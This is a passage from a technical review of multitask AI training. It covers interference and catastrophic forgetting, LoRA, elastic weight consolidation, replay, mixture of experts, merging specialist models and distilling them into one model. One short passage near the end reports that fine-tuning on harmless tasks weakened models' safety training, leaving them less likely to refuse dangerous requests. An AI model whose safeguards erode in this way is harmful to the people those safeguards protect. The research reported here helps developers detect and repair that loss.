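After training the full 7-billion-parameter GEA by imitation, Szot and colleagues gave it reinforcement learning on three sets of tasks. This raised its success at picking up objects from 60.5% to 82.5%, but its Atari score fell from 40.3% to 32.7% of human performance, even though it continued to train on Atari demonstrations. An Atari specialist reached 85%, but it also learned from rewards and from both good and poor play, so the gap does not measure the cost of breadth alone.

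Starting with a strong pretrained model doesn't prevent conflict between distant domains either. In *OmniActor*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to operate phone apps, control a simulated robot arm, or do both.

| Training | Robot tasks | Phone tasks (average of three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Both, all weights shared | 50.5% | 70.3% |
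| Both, almost all weights separate | 59.5% | 75.2% |
| Both, early layers shared and later layers separate | 69.5% | 76.6% |

Simply mixing the data made the model worse at both kinds of task. Separating almost all the weights restored most of the lost performance, which suggests that interference had caused the drop. But the model still scored about 4 percentage points below the specialist on robot tasks. Because the two kinds of task then shared so few weights, the remaining gap may have another cause, such as chance or the way the training was divided.

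The best design shared only the early layers, and it beat both specialists on average. Yang and colleagues had found that the two kinds of data changed the early layers in similar ways and the later layers in different ways. They suggest that both tasks require understanding a scene and an instruction, but tapping a screen and moving an arm require different outputs.

The prediction that generalists would overtake specialists has therefore come true for some agents, including SIMA and OmniActor. SIMA's advantage came from games with much in common, and OmniActor's appeared only after its designers chose which parts of the network the tasks should share. Greater size did not set either agent apart from its specialists.

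### Can skills move between robot bodies?

Robots differ in their joints, hands, sensors and control systems, so the same task can require different movements on each. Bousmalis and colleagues trained RoboCat on two kinds of robot arm with two-fingered grippers, then fine-tuned it to lift a gear with a third kind of arm, which it had never controlled and which had a three-fingered hand. It succeeded in 56% of attempts after 500 demonstrations and 86% after 1,000. Single-task agents built on pretrained vision models did very poorly with 1,000 demonstrations. RoboCat's experience with other arms clearly helped, but it still needed practice on the new one, since an earlier version trained on fewer tasks had no success with that arm before fine-tuning.

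*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a similar test of a Google DeepMind model that had learned to control one type of robot, ALOHA 2. The researchers fine-tuned it on a small amount of data from a different two-armed robot and from a humanoid, and compared it with a strong specialist trained on a single task. Under familiar conditions, the adapted model did as well as the specialist or slightly better, with an average success rate of 63% on the two-armed robot. It did much better than the specialist when the researchers changed the appearance of the scene, the starting positions or the shapes of the objects.

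In that experiment, breadth made the model more robust without making it much better at the task it had practiced. This would help a developer little if the robot repeats one job in a fixed setting, but could help a lot if it works in people's homes. The comparison does not show how much of the robustness came from other robot tasks and how much from the text and images Gemini had learned from. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind continued to work on carrying movements from one robot to another, which it calls "motion transfer".

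*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) finds that robots can often share high-level plans and an understanding of objects and instructions, while movements depend more on each robot's joints and control system. Even after transfer, engineers may have to calibrate the new robot, adjust how it handles contact and force, and teach it to recover safely from mistakes. Similarly, the tasks in OmniActor could share the early layers but needed separate later ones. A specialist for one robot could therefore take much of its perception and planning from a broad model, but it would still need data from that robot to learn how to move.

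## Why do networks forget old tasks, and do large ones still do so?

A network forgets an old task when training on a new one changes weights that the old task depends on. This can happen even if the network has enough capacity for both, because the new task's loss doesn't measure mistakes on the old one. Large language models still forget, but usually only partly, and careful training can prevent much of the forgetting.

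### The first experiments

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. It first learned the 17 sums that include a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it made no mistakes. It then learned the 17 sums that include a two, with no separate practice on the first set. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% within ten, and to zero after 15.

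People forget too, but more gradually. In an older experiment, volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives slowly forgot those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen therefore doubted that networks of this kind could be good models of human memory.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another. Networks that had learned more were also not reliably better at telling studied items from new ones, and were sometimes worse.

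In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the addition network and confirmed the result, but showed that the network kept some of what it had learned. After 40 rounds of training on the twos, it got 12.5% of the ones right. Three rounds of practice on the ones raised this to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%. The network also relearned the ones faster than it learned an equally difficult set of new sums. French notes that later researchers found cases in which the old knowledge was harder to recover.

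The original network had enough capacity to learn all the sums of the digits 1 to 9. It learned every one when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them in random order.

### Forgetting with room to spare

In the one-weight example from the first section, some loss was unavoidable because no value of w suited both tasks. A network with two weights, u and v, can forget one task even when its weights could fit both. Suppose task A has the loss (u + v − 2)² and task B has the loss (u − 3)². Both losses are zero at u = 3 and v = −1, and joint training finds that solution.

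If both weights start at 0 and the network trains on task A alone, both move to 1, because task A's loss treats them alike. Training on task B then moves u to 3 and leaves v at 1, because v has no effect on task B's loss. Task A's loss is now (3 + 1 − 2)² = 4, the same as before any training. The network could have kept task A by lowering v as u rose, but training no longer included task A's loss, which would have pushed v down. In joint training, a network may partly forget a rare task between examples of it, but the next example brings that task's loss back.

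Many early remedies were designed to reduce the overlap between tasks. French's method made each input activate only a few of the network's internal units, so that learning a new pattern changed fewer of the weights used by old ones. It worked as long as there were not too many patterns. But networks with such sparse codes generalized less well to new examples, because the overlap that causes forgetting also lets one task benefit from another.

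Broad training beforehand was more promising. French describes experiments by McRae and Hetherington in which a network first learned a random sample from a highly regular domain. When it then learned new examples, catastrophic interference disappeared, apparently because they resembled what it had already learned. This was an early sign that networks with broad pretraining might forget less than those that start with random weights.

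### Three remedies and their costs

Replay mixes examples of the old task into training on the new one. This restores the missing loss, so in the two-weight example it leads back to the joint solution. But replay requires keeping the old data and processing some of it again. For a language model, that data may amount to trillions of tokens that only the original developer has.

A language model can avoid this problem by generating text that resembles its own training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting them, and adding them modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. When the researchers had it generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one and mixed these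 into the training data, it forgot nothing.

A second approach is to train only a few parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common version, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This saves memory but restricts what the model can learn. The added weights can also still disturb old behavior, because the model uses them together with the originals.

Results differ on how much LoRA reduces forgetting. Biderman and colleagues concluded in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that models trained with it forget less but also learn less. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematics, LoRA led to less learning and more forgetting than full fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir (2026) found in *Spectral Unforgetting* that LoRA avoided about 86% of the damage that full fine-tuning did to other abilities. But full fine-tuning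 also happened to improve some other abilities, and LoRA produced only about 5% of those gains.

The third remedy, elastic weight consolidation, lets all the weights change but penalizes changes to those that mattered most for the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). For a single weight, it adds this penalty to the new task's loss:

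(λ/2) F (w − w_old)².

Here w_old is the weight's value after training on the old task, and λ (lambda) sets the overall strength of the penalty. F is the weight's importance, an estimate of how sharply the old task's loss rises when the weight moves. In a larger network, each weight has its own F and the penalties add up.

In the one-weight example, task A has the loss (w − 1)², so w_old = 1. The curvature of that loss is 2, so F = 2. With λ = 1, training on task B minimizes

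(w + 1)² + (w − 1)²,

which is the joint loss. The lowest point is again w = 0, where each task has a loss of 1. A stronger penalty only shifts the damage from one task to the other. With λ = 3, the weight settles at 0.5, where task A's loss is 0.25 and task B's is 2.25. The penalty can protect an old solution, but it cannot create capacity.

The penalty can also waste capacity the network already has. In the two-weight example, u and v are equally important to task A, so F is 2 for each. With λ = 1, the penalty holds v at 1 and lets u rise only to 2, which leaves each task with a loss of 1, although a solution with no loss exists. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how a fall in v could make up for a rise in u. Tracking pairs of weights would solve this, but a network with a billion weights has about 500 quadrillion pairs. The method also requires the developer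 to store every weight's old value and importance, and to estimate the importances while data from the old task are still available.

### How much do current language models forget?

An average test score can hide forgetting. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, it may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterward.

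Some of those changes are just lucky guesses that became wrong ones, so the researchers subtracted the number expected by chance. Suppose each question in the example has four options. A model that guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer will be wrong about three times for every lucky guess, so its 20 wrong answers imply about 6.7 lucky ones. About 20% of those, or 1.3 questions, would turn into errors by chance, which lowers the figure for forgetting from 10% to 8.7%.

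Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to apply this measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training method, mostly involving released models from the Qwen and Llama families. They also counted answers that changed from wrong to right.

| Further training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate, with more loss in mathematics models | Few |
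| Training a base model to follow instructions | Low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Training a base model to reason | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and large for culture | Many in mathematics and logic |
| Training an instruction-following model to reason, with little data | Few | Few |
| The same, with a lot of data | Varied | Varied |

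In the last group, models trained on a lot of narrow data forgot the most. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained to reason about code, lost many answers and gained few. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mixture, lost fewer and gained more. These were finished models from different developers, so factors other than breadth may explain the difference.

Models sometimes gave wrong answers even though they still had the knowledge. Some code models wrapped their answers in a program, which made the answers hard for the scoring software to find. Harmon and colleagues found that the models appeared to forget a lot when tested with plain chat prompts, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples, although the weights were the same.

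### Capacity and step size

Spare capacity alone doesn't prevent forgetting, but a network with none has to forget something to learn more. Marek and colleagues tested this with models of 6 million parameters trained on English and Spanish text. One had seen about 20 tokens per parameter and another about 17,000, or 100 billion tokens in total. The researchers then trained both further on Spanish, penalizing changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated. The model that had seen less text improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the other could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

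The researchers cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters can store only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes, however much text it is trained on. Because small models are cheap to run, developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Such models may therefore have little room for new skills, which would make it harder to turn one into a specialist without losing its other abilities.

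When the model had enough capacity, forgetting depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Smaller steps reduced forgetting, but the model needed proportionally more of them to learn the new task. With replay, the model could take large steps and learn quickly while forgetting little. Replay also affected forgetting much more than model size did.

Most of these models had 46 million parameters or fewer, but one test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a released model with about a billion. The researchers trained it on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Because Llama's original training data are not public, they had the model generate replay text from only the marker that opens a document. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge.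 Text from another model's training data worked equally well with this penalty. But when the researchers instead trained the model to predict that other text, it forgot more than it did without replay, possibly because it was learning a second new source as well as Verilog.

### Do larger models forget less?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether larger networks forget less. Harmon and colleagues report that Ramasesh and colleagues (2022) found less forgetting in larger pretrained networks, testing sizes up to about 100 million parameters. They also report that Luo and colleagues found more forgetting in larger language models, testing sizes from 1 to 7 billion parameters. In Harmon and colleagues' own comparisons, larger models mostly forgot slightly less.

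Later papers also disagree about whether larger models forget less. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion when fine-tuned for translation. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), larger models consistently forgot more. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations.

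Part of the explanation is probably that model size affects capacity, and a lack of capacity is only one cause of forgetting. Marek and colleagues compared models that had reached the same pretraining loss. A larger model reaches that loss with less training, so it has more spare capacity, and in their experiments it forgot less. Capacity should matter most when there is a lot to learn. This fits the suggestion in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that larger models do forget less when they continue pretraining on large datasets.

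In a short round of fine-tuning, even a small model may have enough capacity for both the old tasks and the new one, and the training settings may affect forgetting more than model size does. Larger models usually need smaller learning rates, so using one rate for all sizes may disrupt the larger models more. The comparison also depends on how forgetting is measured. If a large model's score drops from 80% to 72% and a small one's from 40% to 36%, both have lost a tenth of their score, but the large one has lost twice as many points.

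These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not distinguish between them. They do show that size alone does not reliably prevent forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) caused catastrophic forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model with aggressive settings and largely avoided it with gentler ones, just as in a model half that size.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

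Several experiments suggest that language models forget less when they learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) than when they imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on six tests of other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics.

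Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behavior less than supervised fine-tuning does. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20% and a wrong answer otherwise. The smallest change that removes the errors keeps the two correct answers in proportion, at 75% and 25%. Reinforcement learning tends toward such solutions because it rewards correct answers that the model already gives. If the examples in supervised fine-tuning always use the second answer, the model has to learn to give it 100% of the time instead of 20%, which is a much larger change.

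Shenfeld and colleagues measured this change on the new task using KL divergence, which expresses how much two sets of probabilities differ. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, they also constructed the example answers that required the least change. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers the network learned to give rather than from the use of rewards.

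In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They traced the advantage to on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current model. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but generating new answers with the current model before each pass through the data reduced it substantially.

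Joshi and colleagues argue that these comparisons make supervised fine-tuning look worse than it is, because researchers tend to choose the settings with the best score on the new task. They repeated a tool-use experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model with a lower learning rate and fewer examples per step. The model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on other abilities. They also found a version of supervised fine-tuning that, in one of Chen and colleagues' settings, matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

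Their main comparison used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that is given the example answer. They chose each method's settings based on the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in the average score on nine other abilities.

| New task | Method | Gain on the new task (points) | Loss on other abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
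| Chemistry | Supervised fine-tuning | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| US bar exam | Supervised fine-tuning | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| US bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On chemistry, the two methods performed about equally well overall. On the bar exam, self-distillation, which is on-policy, learned more and forgot less. It also tolerated a wider range of settings on all three tasks tested. The dispute is not settled, because Joshi and colleagues ran few direct comparisons with reinforcement learning, and Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried many settings. But supervised fine-tuning clearly does not have to cause severe forgetting. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns of forgetting in models trained to reason by either method.

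### Lost or suppressed?

If a model fails a test after fine-tuning, the ability may still be present but harder to use. Worked examples restored correct answers in Harmon and colleagues' code models, which is good evidence of this because only the prompt changed. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage was to tasks where a model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Multiple-choice scores were more stable, so some models may have kept the knowledge but become less likely to give a usable answer.

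Abro and Tahir repaired models by editing their weights after fine-tuning. They took two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, fine-tuned separate copies of each on seven tasks, and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. The score fell by at least 3 points in 30 of the 126 comparisons.

The repair uses singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical method, to break the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights into components of different strengths. It discards the weak components as noise and adds the strong ones back to the original weights, with no further training or data. On average, this reversed about 81% of the damage and kept 97% of the score on the fine-tuned task.

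Most of the damage therefore came from changes the new skill did not need. But the repair uses the original weights and could put back information that fine-tuning had erased, so it doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model still had the ability.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, left the fine-tuned weights unchanged and added a correcting network about 0.13% of the model's size. In the main test, this restored the average score on 15 general benchmarks to 93.4% of the original model's and kept 99.5% of the specialized score. A network that small could hardly hold all the general knowledge being tested, so the fine-tuned model must have kept a lot of it. But the repair system was trained on labeled examples of general tasks, so it may have supplied some of the missing skill itself.

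### Does fine-tuning make a model narrow?

Forgetting makes it harder to add skills to a finished model. The developer has to protect earlier abilities during each update and then check that they remain, including abilities nobody had thought to measure. A short sequence of updates is manageable. Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry, tool use and the bar exam in turn, with no catastrophic forgetting. A system that kept learning for years might need thousands of updates, and Marek and colleagues warn that long sequences could also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new.

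A model trained on all its tasks together does not face this limit, because every task stays in the training data and training keeps correcting the weights for it. A developer who still has the original data can also add a skill by retraining on the old and new data together, though that may cost as much as building the model did. Forgetting is therefore a stronger objection to continual learning than to general systems.

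Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to make a system narrow. When Joshi and colleagues chose the settings carefully, fine-tuning their model for chemistry lowered its scores on other abilities by only 1.4 points. Fine-tuning on a single task can even broaden a model's abilities. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, scores on other benchmarks rose by at least 3 points in 55 of the 126 comparisons, nearly twice the number in which they fell by that much.

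Even when a model forgets little, it may lose behavior that its developer wants to keep. Abro and Tahir found that fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakened their models' safety training, and that the same repair restored it. A fine-tuned specialist could therefore keep most of a general model's abilities while becoming less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

Fine-tuning a general model for a specialty usually leaves it with a broad range of other abilities. Low scores outside the specialty are weak evidence that the model lacks those abilities, since a better prompt or a small repair may bring them back. A developer who needs the model to lack them would have to exclude the material that teaches them from the training data from the start, or remove the abilities deliberately and test whether further training restores them.

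## Can one system avoid interference by specialising inside?

One system can avoid much of the interference between tasks by giving them separate weights. PCGrad and similar methods alter the training step and leave all the weights shared, but a developer can also limit which weights each task's training changes. Some systems keep their separate parts when they run, while others begin as separate specialists that the developer later combines into one network. The best combined models now match or nearly match their specialists on most of the tasks the specialists trained for.

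| Method | What is separate | Still separate in use? | What selects the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Blocks within each layer | Yes | A learned router, for each token |
| Language modules | A small block per language in each layer | Yes | The language of the text |
| Expert language models | Whole models | Yes | Usually the language of the text |
| Model merging | Whole models, during training | No | – |
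| Specialist distillation | Whole models, during training | No | The domain of each training question |

### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward part consists of many parallel blocks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the few with the highest scores. With two experts per token, the result is

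output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x),

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁ and E₂ are the two experts, and p₁ and p₂ are weights calculated from their scores.

Suppose a layer's router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and only the top two are used. The usual formula, a softmax over those two scores, gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts receive no gradient from the token, so training on it does not overwrite what they have learned. All tokens still share the router and the attention parameters, so interference can continue there.

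This design adds capacity without a matching rise in computation. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion of them on each token, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Kimi-K2 has 1,043 billion and uses 32 billion. Before specialised training, MiMo scored higher than Kimi on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning (73.2% against 69.2%) but much lower on a test of short factual questions (20.6% against 35.3%). The report attributes the lower factual score to MiMo's limited parameter count. That fits the capacity account of interference, although the two models also had different training data.

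### Do the experts divide by subject?

Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as mathematics or French, despite their name. Developers train the router together with the rest of the network, and they usually add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly so that a few experts don't process them all.

Early evidence on whether experts specialise was mixed. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) examined a model with eight experts per layer and found no obvious division by topic. The router distributed text from biology and philosophy papers among the experts in similar proportions. It responded more to surface features, such as indentation in code. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) examined a model with 64 smaller experts per layer and found clear specialisation for some sources, including scientific papers and code.

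For languages, specialisation depends on the layer. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues found that the first and last layers sent different languages to different experts, while the middle layers sent sentences with the same meaning to similar experts whatever the language. This arrangement makes sense if languages differ mostly in their words and grammar and share most of their concepts.

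Experts can reduce interference without matching human categories. In Dag and colleagues' models, experts removed most of the penalty for adding languages. But when experts have no clear subject, there is no "chemistry expert" to use alone or delete.

The separation also depends on consistent routing. The software that generates a model's answers can differ slightly from the software that trains it, so the same token may go to different experts in each. Reinforcement learning would then adjust experts that did not produce the answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that recording the original route and reusing it in training was crucial for stability.

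### Separate parts for languages

A developer who knows which tasks a model will face can directly assign parts of the model to them. In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (2022), Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues introduced X-MOD, which gives each language a small module in every layer and shares everything else. As the number of languages rose from 13 to 75, a model of the same design in which all languages shared the same modules got worse at each language, even when every language kept the same amount of training. X-MOD largely avoided that loss. Developers could also add a language later by training a new module with the shared weights frozen, which didn't change how the model handled the existing languages.

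*Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues, 2024) went further by training separate copies of one multilingual model on different groups of languages. With the same training computation, these expert models did better than a jointly trained model in every language tested. However, the copies together have several times as many parameters as one model, so some of the gain probably came from the extra capacity.

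### Merging separately trained models

Running several full models is expensive, so developers often try to combine specialists into a single set of weights. If the specialists began as copies of the same model, each can be described by how its training changed the original weights. Averaging the specialists applies the average of those changes, while task arithmetic adds them, often after scaling.

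Suppose two weights start at zero. One specialist changes the first to 1, and the other changes the second to 1. Adding the changes gives (1, 1) and keeps both skills, while averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5) and halves each change. If both specialists had changed the same weight, one to 1 and the other to −1, either method would return it to zero and lose both skills. Merging works best when specialists change different weights. TIES, a more elaborate merging method, discards the smallest changes. Where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total change.

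Two papers from mid-2026 found that specialists merge much better when trained by reinforcement learning than by supervised fine-tuning. One is the study by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, in which supervised fine-tuning on successive tasks damaged a model and reinforcement learning did not. They also trained every weight of two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, logic and code. The table shows the change in average accuracy from the original model across six tests, in percentage points.

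| Training | Supervised, 1.5B | Reinforcement, 1.5B | Supervised, 7B | Reinforcement, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | +5.5 | +9.3 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| One model, tasks mixed | +5.2 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
| One model, tasks in sequence | −8.3 | +10.2 | −11.7 | +7.5 |
| Separate models, changes added | −9.2 | +6.6 | −16.4 | +3.3 |

Zhu and colleagues found that adding the changes kept about 95% of the specialists' scores after reinforcement learning and 66% after supervised fine-tuning. But those scores include what the original model could already do. Merging kept 71% of the improvement from reinforcement learning in the smaller model and 51% in the larger one. Further training on 5% as many examples then raised both merged models above the separate specialists.

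The second row limits what one can conclude about supervised fine-tuning, because a model trained on all four tasks in one mixture did about as well as the specialists, and slightly better at 7 billion parameters. The tasks conflicted badly only when the model learned them at different times or in separate copies, with nothing to correct the damage.

Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, merged pairs of specialist models with 8 billion parameters. The five tasks were mathematics, code, following instructions, logic puzzles and ranking search results. Merging with TIES lowered scores by an average of 19% for models trained by supervised fine-tuning and 7.1% for those trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning had a smaller advantage with plain averaging, where the losses were 22% and 17%. On logic puzzles, even the reinforcement-trained models lost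 24% with TIES.

### Why does reinforcement learning cause less conflict?

Zhu and colleagues' explanation depends on how this type of reinforcement learning scores answers. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the rewards. If two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so the effects on anything all four share, such as format, cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning instead pushes the model toward everything in the example answer, including its wording and style.

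They prove an upper limit on the interference between two tasks, measured by the dot product of their gradients. For supervised fine-tuning, the limit is the product of the two gradients' typical sizes. For reinforcement learning, it is the product of how much each task's gradients vary within a group of answers. That variation is small because one model wrote all the answers to the same question. They measured a typical gradient size of about 7.1 in supervised fine-tuning and a within-group variation of about 0.01 in reinforcement learning. The measured overlap between tasks was also much lower in reinforcement learning, which matters because an upper limit does not show how much interference occurs.

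Ren and colleagues tried to separate the causes. In mathematics, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights a total distance of 6.50, compared with 2.36 for supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. Much of the difference therefore comes from training on answers the model already tends to give. Chen and colleagues explained reduced forgetting in the same way.

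Reinforcement learning also makes smaller changes as the model improves. If an answer earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and the model is right with probability p, the average distance of a reward from its mean is at most √(p(1 − p)). This limit is 0.5 when the model is right half the time and about 0.1 when it is right 99% of the time. The gradient in supervised fine-tuning also shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the examples, so Ren and colleagues overstate the difference between the two methods when they describe supervised fine-tuning as pushing equally hard throughout.

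The direction of the weight changes mattered as well as their size. When Ren and colleagues moved a specialist's weights a fixed distance in a random direction, its performance hardly changed. Moving them the same distance toward another specialist's weights harmed models trained with supervised fine-tuning but not those trained with reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning really avoid conflict?

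Other experiments found more conflict in reinforcement learning. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on following instructions, then mathematics, then software engineering. It ended with only 57% of the improvement that a mathematics specialist made, and its mathematics scores fell during the software stage. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others and so dominated joint training, although the model did not necessarily improve more on them.

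The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used four kinds of reasoning problem, which have a lot in common. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference across five domains, and the domains that helped each other were mainly those that require heavy reasoning. Less similar tasks can interfere with each other. *UI-MOPD* (2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning on mathematics, which shortens a model's reasoning and makes it worse at open-ended writing.

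### Training specialists and distilling them into one model

Several developers now train separate specialists and then distill them into the model they release. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early version, in which the company transferred reasoning ability from one of its R1 models to its general model.

To build DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. It also covered writing and general questions. All the specialists started from the same base model and went through extensive reinforcement learning, then generated training examples for the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says the resulting model was only marginally below the specialists and that further reinforcement learning on mixed tasks effectively removed the gap, but it gives no figures. DeepSeek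 mixed the tasks in this last stage to avoid the forgetting that often occurs when training has many stages.

MiMo-V2-Flash uses a different procedure, called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives two reasons for it. One is the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. The other is that existing methods waste much of what specialists could teach. The procedure has three stages:

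1. Fine-tune a general model on examples from many domains.
2. Train copies of it separately, mostly by reinforcement learning, to produce a specialist for each domain.
3. Return to the general model, now called the student, and let it write its own answers. For each question, the specialist in that domain acts as the teacher and scores every token.

The score for a token is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

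If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.9, the score is 0.59 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.25, the score is −0.69 and training makes it less likely. The student gets thousands of small corrections from a long answer, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may provide only one reward at the end. The student also learns from its own mistakes, which examples written by a specialist might never contain.

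*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has since replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with this kind of distillation, using more than ten teachers. The stated reason is to avoid the performance loss often seen when developers merge weights or train on mixed tasks. GLM-5 also uses it as a final step, according to *UI-MOPD*, while Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses it between stages of reinforcement learning to recover forgotten skills.

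Training specialists separately has practical advantages besides avoiding interference. Ma and colleagues point out that teams can train them in parallel, with different settings for each, and that a failure in one does not disrupt the others. A developer might therefore choose this method even if joint training worked equally well.

### How close does the combined model come?

The MiMo report compares the finished model with the best teacher for each test. Where no specialist was better, the student's own earlier version served as the teacher.

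| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Using tools (Tau2-Bench) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |
| Searching the web (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

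On 10 of the report's 12 tests, the combined model scored within two points of the teacher or ahead of it. The clearest failure was web search, where the combined model kept less than a third of the specialist's improvement. Creative writing got worse even though the teacher was an earlier version of the student, which suggests that training on the other domains did some damage.

The web-search specialist was also the only one in the comparison trained by supervised fine-tuning, which may have contributed to its poor transfer. In *Train4Merge* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists in operating phone apps scored almost the same, 22.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 23.4% after reinforcement learning. The student of the fine-tuned specialist scored 19.9%, and the student of the reinforcement-trained one scored 24.2%. The gap between the students is only 15 successes in 351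 attempts, but students of reinforcement-trained teachers also did better in the other two domains tested. The reinforcement-trained teachers' weights had changed less from the original, so their students may have had less to change.

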